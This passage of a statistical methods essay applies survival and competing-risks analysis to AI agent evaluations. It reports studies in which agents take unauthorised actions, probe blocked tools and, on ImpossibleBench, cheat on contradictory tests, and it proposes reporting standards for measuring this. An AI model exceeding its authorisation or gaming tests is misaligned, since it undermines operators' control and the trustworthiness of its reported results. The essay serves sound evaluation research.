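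Rerunning crashed attempts can introduce length bias even when crashes are random. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of crashing, and without crashes half of all attempts at a task would succeed after 20 steps and half would fail after 200. Then 82% of the short attempts finish, but only 13% of the long ones. Keeping the first complete attempt gives a measured success rate of 86% instead of 50%. Treating each crashed attempt as censored at the step where it crashed avoids this bias. With *SpecPath*'s 20-minute time limit the effect is probably small, but it could be large for runs that last many hours.

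### Forecasts scored on stopped runs

Raghu and colleagues apply these distinctions to the different problem of scoring an agent's forecasts of its own success. At each step the agent reports a probability $F_t$ that it will eventually succeed. They use proper scoring rules, under which an honest probability gets the best expected score. Their main rule gives $\ln F_t$ if the run succeeds and $\ln(1 - F_t)$ if it fails, averaged over steps with more weight on early ones.

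For stopped runs they make two assumptions. The first is that, given the task, the stopping time is independent of when the outcome would have become clear. The second is that, given the log up to the stop, the fact that the limit stopped the run says nothing more about whether it would have succeeded. A stopped run then gets the expected score

$$q \ln F_t + (1 - q)\ln(1 - F_t),$$

where $q$ is the probability of success if the run had continued from that point. When $q$ is unknown, they set it to zero, which scores the run as a failure.

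Raghu and colleagues tested this with Gemma 4 31B on 500 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, with a limit of 30 steps. Of the 500 runs, 163 reached an outcome, 145 hit the step limit, and 192 ended in parser failures. They treated the step-limit runs as censored and excluded the parser failures as informative censoring.

The agent's recalibrated forecasts scored −0.816 on completed runs alone and −0.657 with the step-limit runs added, an improvement of 0.159 (95% interval 0.133 to 0.188). This improvement came from the added runs, which the evaluator counts as failures, and not from better forecasting. The forecasts averaged 0.38, which is too low for the completed runs, since the published scores imply that about 118 of those 163 runs (72%) succeeded. The same low forecasts score well on failures. A more confident forecast, taken from token probabilities and averaging about 0.70,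 had its score fall by 2.07 points when the step-limit runs were added.

The change also moved the agent's stated confidence from slightly better than a constant forecast (by 0.008) to slightly worse (by 0.003) under one of four weightings of the steps. Differences that small could easily be noise. Treating the parser failures as censored too would have raised the score by about 0.04 without changing the main conclusion.

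### Weighting the runs that continue

Raghu and colleagues recommend inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting, or related methods, for informative stops. The weighting makes the runs that continued also represent similar runs that were stopped. If a rule stops three quarters of the runs with a failing test, each such run that continues gets a weight of 4.

First, estimate $\hat p_i(k)$, the probability that the rule stops run $i$ at step $k$, given the task and the log so far. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*, a study of clinical trials, does this with a logistic regression on data pooled over all visits, which correspond to steps here. The weight of a run still at risk at step $t$ is

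$$W_i(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \frac{1}{1 - \hat p_i(k)}.$$

Then calculate the hazard with weighted counts, where $D_i(t) = 1$ if run $i$ has the event at step $t$:

$$\hat h_w(t) = \frac{\sum_{i \text{ at risk}} W_i(t)\,D_i(t)}{\sum_{i \text{ at risk}} W_i(t)}.$$

Multiplying the terms $1 - \hat h_w(t)$ gives a weighted Kaplan–Meier curve.

*Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* lists the method's requirements: the model for stopping must be correct, no unrecorded factor may affect both stopping and outcome, and every kind of run must have some chance of continuing. Most monitors violate the last condition. If a monitor stops every run whose score crosses a threshold, $\hat p_i(k) = 1$ for those runs, the weight would be infinite, and no similar run continues that could represent them.

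An evaluator can avoid this problem by letting a random share of the flagged runs continue. In the example with 100 runs, the monitor flagged 54. If a random half of them continue, we expect 2 of those 27 runs to succeed. Each of the 27 gets a weight of 2, so the estimate is $(36 + 2 \times 2)/(46 + 2 \times 27) = 40/100$, which is correct. The evaluator doesn't need to model the stopping process because they chose the probability of continuing.

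### Worst-case bounds and sensitivity analysis

If the data contain no suitable stand-ins, the evaluator can still calculate how much the stopped runs could matter. Let $N$ be the number of runs, $s$ the number of observed successes and $m$ the number of stopped runs. Eventual success lies between

$$\frac{s}{N} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s + m}{N}.$$

For the ten invented runs, the bounds are the 40% and 80% given earlier. They need no assumption about why the runs stopped, but the gap between them equals the share of runs that were stopped. The widths add when two models are compared, so if the cap stopped 20% of each model's runs, the bounds on the difference between the models would be 40 percentage points apart.

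A sensitivity analysis looks at the cases in between. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* supposes that only a share $\delta$ of the missing outcomes is informative. Applied to a single success rate, with $\mu$ the success rate among finished runs and $\pi$ the share of runs that were stopped, its bounds are

$$\mu - \delta\pi\mu \quad \text{and} \quad \mu + \delta\pi(1 - \mu).$$

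For the ten runs, $\mu = 4/6$ and $\pi = 0.4$. Setting $\delta = 1$ gives the worst-case range, $\delta = 0.5$ gives 53% to 73%, and $\delta = 0$ gives 67%, the same as dropping the stopped runs. Assuming independent censoring differs from setting $\delta = 0$ because it means comparing run C only with runs that lasted beyond 3 thousand tokens.

Assuming the best or worst outcome for every censored case can change a conclusion. *Early analgesic response to interventional pain procedures in hospitalized patients* compared the survival of cancer patients who responded to pain treatment with that of patients who did not. The log-rank test gave a p-value of 0.13 when patients lost to follow-up were censored, 0.21 when they were all assumed to have survived the year, and 0.026 when they were all assumed to have died at last contact.

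### Continuing a random sample

The most informative remedy is to continue some of the stopped runs. Statisticians call this double sampling, and *Double Sampling for Informatively Missing Data* applies it to patients whose outcomes are missing from health records. If a random sample of the $m$ stopped runs succeeds at a rate $\hat q$, the estimate of eventual success is

$$\hat p = \frac{s + m\,\hat q}{N}.$$

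Random selection is essential, since continuing only the promising runs would make $\hat q$ too high.

Raghu and colleagues continued stopped runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches. Of 2,000 runs, 1,529 finished, and 58.3% of those succeeded. A seven-step limit stopped 458, and 13 ended in parser failures. They sampled 100 of the stopped runs, continued each up to ten times, and kept the 87 that had at least five usable continuations. The average success rate for these 87 runs was 24.0%, with a 95% interval from 15.2% to 32.7%. About two thirds of them had no successful continuations, while 23% succeeded more than half the time.

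They used these rates to check their scoring method, but the same rates can be used to estimate eventual success. With parser failures counted as failures, the worst-case bounds are 45% and 67%. The sample estimate is 50%, and the interval for the continued runs corresponds to 48% to 52%. Dropping the stopped runs would give 58%, which is clearly too high. The 13 sampled runs without enough usable continuations add some uncertainty, but the estimate stays between 49% and 52% even if all of them would have failed or all would have succeeded.

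To continue a stopped run, the evaluator needs a saved copy of its state, including any files and programs the agent was using. Saving this state for every stopped run lets the evaluator wait to draw the sample until they know how many runs the limit stopped.

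## Runs that can end in several ways

The Kaplan–Meier curve for the ten invented runs gives an estimate that about 79% would finish within 10 thousand tokens. It doesn't show how many would finish with the right answer, because it counts right and wrong answers as the same event. Agent runs can end in even more ways. An agent may submit correct work, submit wrong work, decide it can't do the task and stop, or take an action that nobody authorised. If the first of these to happen ends the run, it is a competing event for the others.

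### Cause-specific hazards and cumulative incidence

Let $T$ be the length at which a run ends by itself and $J$ the kind of ending. The cause-specific hazard of ending $k$ is the probability that a run ends in that way at step $t$, given that it was still going just before:

$$h_k(t) = P(T = t,\ J = k \mid T \ge t).$$

(The term "cause" comes from studies of causes of death.) A run ends in only one way, so these hazards add up to the total hazard $h(t)$. The survival function is the product of the terms $1 - h(t)$, as before.

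The cumulative incidence of ending $k$ is the probability that a run has ended in that way by step $t$:

$$F_k(t) = P(T \le t,\ J = k).$$

To end in way $k$ at step $s$, a run must get through the first $s-1$ steps without any ending and then have that one. The probability of this is $S(s-1)\,h_k(s)$, and adding up the steps gives

$$F_k(t) = \sum_{s=1}^{t} S(s-1)\,h_k(s).$$

The factor $S(s-1)$ depends on every hazard, so the incidence of correct answers can change when wrong answers come earlier or later, even if the hazard of a correct answer stays the same. At any length, the incidences of all the endings and the probability that the run is still going add up to 1.

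### The Aalen–Johansen estimator

To estimate the incidence, replace each hazard with the observed share of the risk set. If $d_{kj}$ of the $n_j$ runs at risk end in way $k$ at length $t_j$, then

$$\hat F_k(t) = \sum_{t_j \le t} \hat S(t_{j-1})\,\frac{d_{kj}}{n_j}.$$

This is the Aalen–Johansen estimator. Its survival term is the Kaplan–Meier estimate treating all endings as the same event, as *Deep Kernel Aalen-Johansen Estimator* (2025) notes. When runs end in different ways at the same step, the estimator uses the survival from before that step for every kind of ending, as *ATLAS* (2026) specifies in its step-by-step version.

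For the ten runs, the calculation is:

| Length (thousand tokens) | At risk | Ending | Survival before | Added | Correct so far | Wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | correct | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | wrong | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 7 | correct | 0.800 | 0.114 | 0.214 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 5 | wrong | 0.686 | 0.137 | 0.214 | 0.237 |
| 7 | 4 | correct | 0.549 | 0.137 | 0.351 | 0.237 |
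| 9 | 2 | correct | 0.411 | 0.206 | 0.557 | 0.237 |

If every run had a cap of 10 thousand tokens, an estimated 55.7% would end correctly, 23.7% would end wrongly, and 20.6% would still be going. Only 40% of the runs were observed to end correctly. The 55.7% estimate is very imprecise because run I alone accounts for 20.6 percentage points of it. Run I counts for this much because, by 9 thousand tokens, it also represents parts of runs C, E and H.

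Based on the same table, a run still going after 6 thousand tokens has a 62.5% chance of giving a correct answer by 10 thousand tokens, calculated as (0.557 − 0.214) / 0.549.

The estimator requires the same censoring assumption as Kaplan–Meier, applied to every kind of ending. As with Kaplan–Meier, it reduces to a simple fraction if all runs have the same cap, and $\hat F_k(t)$ is then the share of runs that have ended in way $k$ by length $t$.

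### Wrong answers treated as censored

Standard Kaplan–Meier software accepts only two codes, event and censored. An analyst interested in correct answers may be tempted to give the wrong answers the censored code. On the ten runs, this leaves four events, at 1, 4, 7 and 9 thousand tokens, with the same risk sets as before:

$$1 - \frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{6}{7}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = 0.711.$$

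The figure is too high because the estimator treats runs B and F as if a cap had stopped them and redistributes their weight to the runs that outlasted them, eight for B and four for F. Much of that weight ends up on correct answers. Applying the same method to wrong answers, with the correct ones censored, gives 0.289. The two figures add up to 1.000, even though 21% of runs would be unfinished.

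The figure of 0.711 applies to a hypothetical world without wrong answers, in which runs B and F would have continued with the same prospects as the others. Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis (2026), in *The Loss or the Architecture?*, give this reason for not fitting a separate model to each cause with the other causes censored. An evaluator can approximate such a world by rejecting wrong answers and letting the agent continue. But an agent that has just given a wrong answer may have worse prospects than one that is still working, so running that evaluation is better than inferring its result from this one.

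Some cases would have the event by time $t$ if there were no competing events. Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025) prove in *Competing Risks* that the relative overestimate equals the share of these cases in which a competing event would have come first. For the ten runs, it is (0.711 − 0.557) / 0.711, or 22%.

This bias can hide a large difference between models, even when they have equal caps. Suppose two models both have a 5% chance per step of finishing correctly, but the first has a 1% chance per step of submitting a wrong answer and the second has a 10% chance. Within 20 steps, 59% of the first model's runs end correctly, compared with 32% of the second's. Treating wrong answers as censored gives both models an expected score of 64%.

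The mistake is common in medicine. *Competing risks and the clinical community* (2012) found competing-risks issues in 70% of 50 clinical studies from high-impact journals, and according to Jeanselme and colleagues, more than half of the affected studies handled them inadequately. In *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, Austin, Lee and Fine (2016) estimated the five-year risk of cardiovascular death for patients admitted to hospital with heart failure. The estimate was 43.0% when they treated deaths from other causes as censored and 36.8% when they calculated the cumulative incidence.

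### Wrong answers placed at infinite time

The opposite shortcut is to say that a run that has failed will never succeed, and to give it an infinite event time. The run then stays in the risk set for good. Arkhangelskiy treats hard failures of robots this way. On the ten runs, B and F stay in the risk set after they end, so it contains 8, 6 and 4 runs at 4, 7 and 9 thousand tokens instead of 7, 4 and 2:

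$$1 - \frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{7}{8}\cdot\frac{5}{6}\cdot\frac{3}{4} = 0.508.$$

This is lower than the correct 0.557 because failed runs are overrepresented in the risk set. By 9 thousand tokens, caps have removed C, E and H, but caps never remove failed runs, so failures make up half of the risk set at that point.

Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, explain that giving failed runs infinite times works only if no run is censored before the study ends. Otherwise each failed run needs a weight equal to the estimated chance that a cap would not yet have stopped it, had it kept going. This weight shrinks as caps remove other runs.

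In the ten runs, a cap stopped one of the eight runs still going at 3 thousand tokens, one of six at 5 thousand and one of three at 8 thousand. Run B therefore counts as 7/8 of a run at 4 thousand tokens, as 7/8 × 5/6 = 0.729 at 7 thousand, and as 0.486 at 9 thousand. Run F failed after the first two of those caps, so it counts fully at 7 thousand and as 2/3 at 9 thousand. The weighted risk sets are 7.875, 5.729 and 3.153, and the estimate becomes

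$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10}\right)\left(1 - \frac{1}{7.875}\right)\left(1 - \frac{1}{5.729}\right)\left(1 - \frac{1}{3.153}\right) = 0.557,$$

the same as Aalen–Johansen.

Evaluators usually know the cap of a run that finished early, whereas medical researchers rarely know when a patient who died would otherwise have left the study. Evaluators can therefore also remove each failed run from the risk set at its own cap. If all caps are equal, assigning failed runs infinite times gives the right answer up to the cap without weights.

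### Cause-specific hazards and the Fine–Gray model

The risk set that keeps failed runs belongs to a regression model that Fine and Gray introduced in 1999. The model works with the subdistribution hazard, which is the chance of ending $k$ at step $t$ among all runs that have not yet ended in that way, including those that have ended in another way:

$$\lambda_k(t) = P(T = t,\ J = k \mid T \ge t \text{ or } (T < t,\ J \ne k)) = \frac{F_k(t) - F_k(t-1)}{1 - F_k(t-1)}.$$

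At 9 thousand tokens, the cause-specific hazard of a correct answer in the ten runs is 1/2, because one of the two runs still going finishes correctly. The subdistribution hazard is 0.206 / (1 − 0.351) = 0.317. Putter and colleagues call the ratio of the second hazard to the first the reduction factor. Here it is 0.63, so an estimated 63% of the enlarged risk set is still running.

Putter and colleagues note that most people find it unnatural to count finished runs as at risk. They argue that it is less unnatural than it seems, because an analyst who compares groups can get the same estimates from the ordinary risk sets by correcting for the reduction factor. The advantage of the subdistribution hazard $\lambda_k$ is that it determines $F_k$ without any other hazard. In the Fine–Gray model, a change of prompt or model multiplies $\lambda_k$ by a constant, so a ratio above 1 always means a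 higher incidence, which is not true of a ratio of cause-specific hazards.

The cause-specific hazard is the probability that a run still going will end in a given way at the next step. The subdistribution hazard shows how a change affects the total share of runs that end that way. Austin and colleagues repeat the usual advice to use the cause-specific hazard to study causes and the subdistribution hazard to predict risk.

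The answers can differ a lot. Putter and colleagues analysed 1,835 adults who had received stem-cell transplants for chronic myeloid leukaemia, 421 of whom relapsed and 641 of whom died without a relapse. Among patients still alive and free of relapse, those with a high risk score relapsed at about 3.1 times the rate of those with a low score. The corresponding Fine–Gray ratio was only 1.9. High-risk patients also died sooner from other causes, so fewer lived long enough to relapse.

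Fine–Gray ratios are easy to misread as effects on the process that produces an event. Statistical Horizons argues that the model is not valid for causal inference and can be completely misleading, and recommends cause-specific hazards instead. I think this is right for an evaluator who wants to know why an intervention works, because the Fine–Gray ratio for unauthorised actions can change merely because the agent submits its work earlier. But a forecast of how many deployed runs will include an unauthorised action should reflect that change, since earlier submission does affect how many runs include one.

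The Fine–Gray model also has technical drawbacks. If the cause-specific hazards in two conditions are proportional, the subdistribution hazards generally are not, so a proportional cause-specific hazards model and a Fine–Gray model usually can't both be exactly right. Djangang, Han and Sanyal (2025), in *Comparative Review of Modern Competing Risk Methods in High-dimensional Settings*, warn that separate Fine–Gray models for each ending may rest on incompatible assumptions. The subdistribution hazard is also awkward for predicting the future of an ongoing run, because its risk set includes runs that have already ended.

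### Lower incidence through earlier endings

Suppose that at each step an agent has a 2% chance of finishing correctly, a 1% chance of submitting wrong work and a 1% chance of taking an unauthorised action, with a cap of 50 steps. A new prompt urging it to submit quickly raises the chance of a wrong submission to 5% per step and leaves the other two per-step chances unchanged.

| Outcome within 50 steps | Old prompt | New prompt |
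|---|---|---|
| Correct submission | 43.5% | 24.6% |
| Wrong submission | 21.8% | 61.5% |
| Unauthorised action | 21.8% | 12.3% |
| Still running | 13.0% | 1.5% |

The share of runs with an unauthorised action falls by almost half because the agent takes fewer steps, although its chance of taking such an action at each step is unchanged. The prompt's only direct effect is to produce wrong answers sooner, but an evaluation that reports only this rate would make it look like a safety improvement.

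Klippert, Friedrich and Pauly (2026), in *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings*, describe the medical version. A cancer treatment that causes fatal heart disease will reduce deaths from cancer even if it does nothing against the cancer. Data from Austin and colleagues show a similar pattern in heart-failure patients. Those who also had cancer had a lower incidence of cardiac death (subdistribution hazard ratio 0.82), but the rate of cardiac death among those still alive was almost the same as in other patients (cause-specific hazard ratio 0.96).

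If the extra endings in the example were decisions to stop and ask a person, the same fall in unauthorised actions could be what the developer wanted. The evaluator therefore has to report the incidence of every ending. Also reporting the cause-specific hazards shows whether the behaviour itself changed or only the time available for it, although later hazards can also shift because different runs remain in the risk set.

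### Bouke's model of unauthorised actions

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, applies this framework to agent safety. Earlier work on agents, such as *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, fitted hazard models to a single kind of ending. In Bouke's model a run has up to $K$ steps, which Bouke calls attempts, and can end at any of them in three main ways:

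- The agent completes the task within its authorisation, with hazard $s$.
- The agent stops safely, by declaring the task infeasible or handing it to a person, with hazard $g$.
- The agent's action has an effect outside what the operator allowed, with hazard $e$. Bouke calls this scope escape.

A monitor that can stop the run adds a fourth ending, with hazard $d$. A run that reaches step $K$ without ending is censored. Endings that fit none of these, such as a false claim of success, get a separate code.

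The hazard of an unauthorised effect is a product, $e = ab$, where $a$ is the chance that the agent attempts something out of bounds at a given step and $b$ is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. A blocked attempt does not end the run. An agent that makes such attempts at 8% of steps and succeeds a quarter of the time has the same $e$ as one that makes them at 2% of steps and always succeeds. Better training would mainly lower $a$ and tighter permissions would mainly lower $b$, though Bouke notes that $a$ and $b$ are not fully separate, since what an agent attempts depends on what the environment makes available.

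Recording only successful attempts can therefore mislead. Bouke cites an evaluation in which one model tried a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. In another evaluation, agents made no unauthorised tool calls in 840 runs, at either low or maximum reasoning effort. The software blocked the prohibited tools, so $b$ was zero and no violation was possible. The agents still probed the rules more often at maximum effort than at low effort.

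If the hazards are constant and add up to $h$, the cumulative incidence of an unauthorised effect within $K$ steps is

$$F_E(K) = \frac{e}{h}\left[1 - (1-h)^K\right].$$

With an unlimited budget, this probability becomes $e/h$. When the task is impossible, $s$ is zero, and only safe stopping or a monitor keeps the probability below 1.

Bouke uses the formula to show that the ratio of two hazards does not determine the chance of either ending within a fixed budget. Suppose runs can end only in completion or an unauthorised effect. If both hazards are 0.01 per step, the chance of an unauthorised effect within ten steps is 0.092 by Bouke's figures (0.091 when recalculated). If both are 0.10, it is 0.446. The ratio is 1 in both cases, and both chances would reach 0.5 with an unlimited budget, but the first is lower at ten steps because 82% of runs are still going. A comparison of hazards therefore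 needs to include the total hazard or the budget.

The formula can also be turned round to give the largest budget that keeps the incidence below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon < e/h$ this is

$$K_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1 - \varepsilon h/e)}{\ln(1-h)} \right\rfloor.$$

With a tolerance of 5%, the slower process may run for five steps and the faster one for none. Bouke stresses that these limits are not guaranteed, because they assume constant hazards that don't depend on the budget. An agent that becomes more reckless after repeated failures would exceed the tolerance sooner.

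Dividing a budget of steps among several agents can change the risk of an unauthorised effect. Under the slower process, ten independent agents with ten steps each have a 62% chance that at least one causes such an effect, compared with 43% for one agent with a hundred steps. The single agent stops once it completes the task, but in the group the other agents continue after one succeeds. If the agents share an environment or the same underlying model, they may not be independent, and the 62% would then no longer hold.

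The model covers only the first ending, so it leaves out what an agent does after an unauthorised effect, such as noticing it and stopping. It also treats a decision to stop as final. In HopRefusalBench, a test of search agents that Bouke discusses, further searching overturned between 20% and 67% of initially correct refusals. An evaluator has to decide in advance whether such a refusal ends the run.

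### An audit of 102 evaluations

Bouke then checked whether published evaluations record enough to estimate these hazards. The audit covers 102 multi-step agent evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026. Each measures at least one relevant behaviour, such as unauthorised actions, stopping on impossible tasks or running out of budget.

| What the evaluation reports | Number of 102 |
|---|---|
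| An unauthorised effect or a violated specification | 87 |
| Safe stopping as an outcome of its own | 26 |
| Both of these as outcomes of their own | 20 |
| Blocked tries separately from successful ones, at least partly | 23 |
| Running out of budget separately from failure, at least partly | 20 |
| Whether the agent knows its budget, at least partly | 10 |
| Step-by-step records, at least partly | 26 |

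Seventy-nine evaluations did not separate budget exhaustion from failure, and 90 did not report whether the agent knew its budget. No evaluation recorded all the information needed for the model. The study of 840 runs at two levels of effort came closest, but it had no code for safe stopping.

ImpossibleBench shows why these gaps matter. Its coding tests contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by cheating. When GPT-5 could flag a task for a person, its cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Bouke thinks this is consistent with more safe stopping, but the benchmark did not record the flags as an outcome. The option might also have made the agent less inclined to cheat at each step, and we can't tell these explanations apart from the published rates.

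Merging failure with an exhausted budget causes a similar loss. If the log of the ten invented runs showed only four successes and six failures, anywhere from none to six of the runs could have given wrong answers. If every run has the same cap, though, the share with an unauthorised effect by that cap is still correct. With step-by-step records, the run lengths also show how many runs were at risk at each step, however the evaluation labelled their endings. Bouke's rule seems too strict in these cases, because it marks down every evaluation that merges the two endings.

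The counts also depend on judgement. Bouke, the sole author, designed both the model and the questions, and acknowledges that the questions favour what the model needs. A second coder checked a sample of 30 evaluations without seeing the first answers. The two coders agreed in 87% of cases on whether an evaluation coded safe stopping at all, but in only 73% to 77% on whether it separated blocked tries, separated exhausted budgets or released its records. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.31 and 0.47 on the last three questions. A third pass rechecked 50 evaluations, including all those with step-by-step records, leaving 52 coded only once.

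If a paper doesn't mention a distinction, Bouke's coding treats it as absent. The 79 may therefore include evaluations whose unpublished logs do record exhausted budgets, so the count measures reporting better than data collection. The 87 combine effects outside the agent's authorisation with solutions that violate the specification, and the audit doesn't show how many evaluations measure each. Resolving the doubtful answers in either direction would change the 79 to at most 90 and put the number of evaluations with both outcomes, currently 20, between 19 and 27. Even under the most generous reading, no evaluation records everything. The evaluations that the search found may not represent the whole field.

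### A reporting standard

Bouke turns the gaps into a minimum standard for evaluations:

- State the unit in which steps are counted, the budget in that unit, and whether the agent knows the budget.
- Code safe stopping as an ending separate from failure, and report its rate.
- Separate budget exhaustion from failure, and report the share of runs that ran out.
- Record blocked tries separately from unauthorised effects, which requires logging the environment's response to each try.
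- Release step-by-step records, or at least the number of each kind of event at each step.

The unit matters because the audited evaluations used seventeen different ones, from tool calls to minutes, and hazards in different units can't be compared. Whether the agent knew its budget matters because an agent that knew may behave differently under a different budget.

The full record has one row per step. Besides the event, each row shows whether the agent tried to stop and whether the software allowed it. Without this information, an agent that tries to give up but can't looks the same as one that never tries. Bouke also asks that incident reports state whether the task was possible within the agent's authorisation and whether the agent had a way to stop.

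The last item in the list is easy to satisfy. The Aalen–Johansen table above uses only the number of runs at risk and the number of each ending at each length, so benchmark developers could publish these counts without releasing any transcripts, as long as they also report where caps stopped runs. Separate counts for each task would be better, since runs of the same task are related and Bouke's estimator resamples them together when calculating intervals. So far Bouke has tested the estimator only on a small trial with a local model, to check that the code works.

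## Modelling risk step by step

The estimators so far describe one group of runs at a time. A regression fitted directly to the step-by-step records that Bouke asks for can relate the hazard to several features at once, including features that change during a run.

### One row per run and step

Preparing the data means splitting each run into one row per step, up to the step where the event happened or a cap stopped the run. The outcome is 1 on the row where the event happens and 0 on every other row. These are the rows for the first three of the ten invented runs. A step is a thousand tokens, the event is finishing, and runs A, B, D, E and G used the new prompt, as in the log-rank example.

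| Run | Step | New prompt | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Run C contributes three zeros and then drops out of the data because it reached its cap. If the event were defined as a correct answer, run B would also contribute only zeros, and the regression would estimate the cause-specific hazard.

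The model for the hazard of run $i$ at step $t$ is

$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + \beta^\top X_i(t).$$

$X_i(t)$ holds the features of the run, and each step has its own intercept $\alpha_t$, so the hazard can take any shape over the run. For runs with hundreds of steps, a smooth curve or one intercept per block of steps is more practical. A feature that changes during the run, such as the number of failed tests, must be measured before the step. Otherwise the model may use consequences of the event to predict it.

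Ordinary logistic regression software can fit this model. Run B's record has probability $(1-h(1))\,h(2)$ and run C's has probability $(1-h(1))(1-h(2))(1-h(3))$, so each row contributes one factor, just as a separate yes-or-no observation would. Having several rows from one run therefore requires no correction, but having several runs of one task does, usually clustering the standard errors by task.

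The exponential of a coefficient is an odds ratio. In the simplest version, with one intercept for all steps, the new prompt has 4 finishes in 19 rows and the old one has 2 in 36. The odds are 4/15 and 2/34, so the odds ratio is 4.5 and the coefficient is 1.51. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the hazards when the hazards are small, but not when they are larger. For example, an odds ratio of 8.65 raises a hazard of 1% to 8%, but a hazard of 20% to 68%.

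### Cox and accelerated failure-time models

The Cox model, which dates from 1972, is the best-known regression for event times. It works with the hazard rate in continuous time:

$$h(t \mid X) = h_0(t)\,\exp(\beta^\top X).$$

The baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ can have any shape, and the model estimates $\beta$ without it. At each length where an event happens, the probability that run $i$ is the one that has it, out of the whole risk set, is

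$$\frac{\exp(\beta^\top X_i)}{\sum_{k \text{ at risk}} \exp(\beta^\top X_k)}.$$

The estimate is the value of $\beta$ that makes the product of these probabilities as large as possible.

For the two prompts, the Cox model gives a hazard ratio of 7.9, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 75. The ratio is higher than 4.5 mainly because the model compares runs only at the same length. One of the two finishes with the old prompt came at 9 thousand tokens, when no run with the new prompt was left, so it drops out of the comparison. Giving the logistic model a separate intercept for each step has much the same effect.

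The Cox model assumes that the new prompt multiplies the hazard by the same number at every length (proportional hazards). The logistic model makes the same assumption about the odds. The robot policies described earlier violate proportional hazards because ACT was ahead on fast placements and fell behind later, so a single hazard ratio would average the two phases.

The standard check for proportional hazards uses Schoenfeld residuals. Each event's residual is the feature's value in the run that had the event minus the model's predicted average. Run F finished at 6 thousand tokens with the old prompt (value 0), and the predicted average was 0.67, so the residual is −0.67. Under proportional hazards, the residuals show no trend with length. With one row per step, the analyst can instead add the product of the feature and the step number to the regression and test its coefficient. If the effect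 changes with length, separate ratios for early and late steps are more informative than one average.

Accelerated failure-time (AFT) models describe effects on length instead of hazard:

$$\log T = \mu + \theta^\top X + \sigma\varepsilon.$$

A feature multiplies the event time by $e^{\theta}$, its acceleration factor. A factor of 0.5 means runs reach the event in half as many tokens, which is easier to relate to a budget than a hazard ratio. But the analyst has to choose a distribution for $\varepsilon$. One common choice makes $T$ follow a Weibull distribution, with $S(t) = \exp\{-(t/\lambda)^k\}$, whose hazard rises if $k$ is above 1 and falls if $k$ is below 1. An acceleration factor $a$ is then equivalent to a hazard ratio of $a^{-k}$, so the Weibull model also has proportional hazards, unlike the log-normal and log-logistic models.

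### Agents waiting for a larger reward

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung used the row-per-step model in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*. They adapted a psychology experiment in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, each representing a minute, the agent either waited or claimed the smaller reward, which ended the run. The prompt could give the agent an age and an attitude to sweets, show it what its peers were doing, and require it to question itself before deciding. The study covered eight models and 64 combinations of these factors, with 84,540 runs in total.

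Averaged over conditions, agents claimed early in 17.6% of runs, including 6.2% at the first step. The raw count, 14,025 claims, is 16.6% of all runs. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, a companion study by the same researchers, used 19,200 agents, all on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 24.1% claimed early. The table gives odds ratios for claiming at a given step.

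| Comparison | Eight models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Child persona, compared with adult | 8.65 | 66.3 |
| Senior persona, compared with adult | 5.60 | 7.55 |
| Likes sweets, compared with craves them | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Neutral about sweets, compared with craves them | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Self-questioning required, compared with optional | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Isolated, compared with seeing peers | 0.99 | 0.78 |

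The personas had by far the largest effects. When the companion study removed both age and attitude to sweets from the prompt, nearly all agents waited until the end. An agent told that it is a child who craves sweets may claim at once because it is portraying that child accurately. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether agents abandon long-term goals without such a prompt.

Odds ratios can also make an effect look larger than it is. In the companion study, isolation lowered the odds of claiming at each step by 22%, but 76.3% of agents waited to the end in isolation, compared with 75.4% with visible peers. This is probably because some personas make most agents claim and others make almost none claim, and in both cases a change in the odds affects few runs.

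The effect of isolation is no longer significant in the eight-model study (p = 0.51). Peers may still influence individual models, because a single coefficient averages over models that may react in opposite directions. It also averages over steps. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini, concentrated in the first few minutes for Gemini, and highest at the start and end for Llama 3.1 8B. Child and craving personas mainly enlarged the early spike, so an odds ratio of 8.65 is probably too low for the first steps and too high for later ones. Interaction terms for persona, model and step would measure these differences directly.

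A run that reaches the end isn't right-censored, although both studies describe it that way. The agent has completed the task successfully by waiting, so it gets its larger reward and no claim can follow.

The curves and odds ratios are the same either way, because success comes only after the last decision and every run has the same horizon. But the conclusions differ. The 82% of runs that never claimed are final successes, not runs in which a claim was still to come. The curve also cannot be extended past step 20, because the agents know how long they have to wait, so a 40-step version would be a different task.

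Bogdanov and colleagues also report a median time to claiming of about 17 steps. Since 82% of agents never claimed, the survival curve stays above one half and has no median. They present 17 as the median among agents that did claim, but their restricted mean of 16.47 steps rules that out. If each agent that never claimed counts as 19 steps, those agents contribute 0.8245 × 19 = 15.67 steps to the mean. That leaves 0.80 steps for the 17.55% that claimed, an average of 4.6 steps each. A group with a median of 17 would average at least 8.5 steps, because at least half of its agents would have taken 17 or more.

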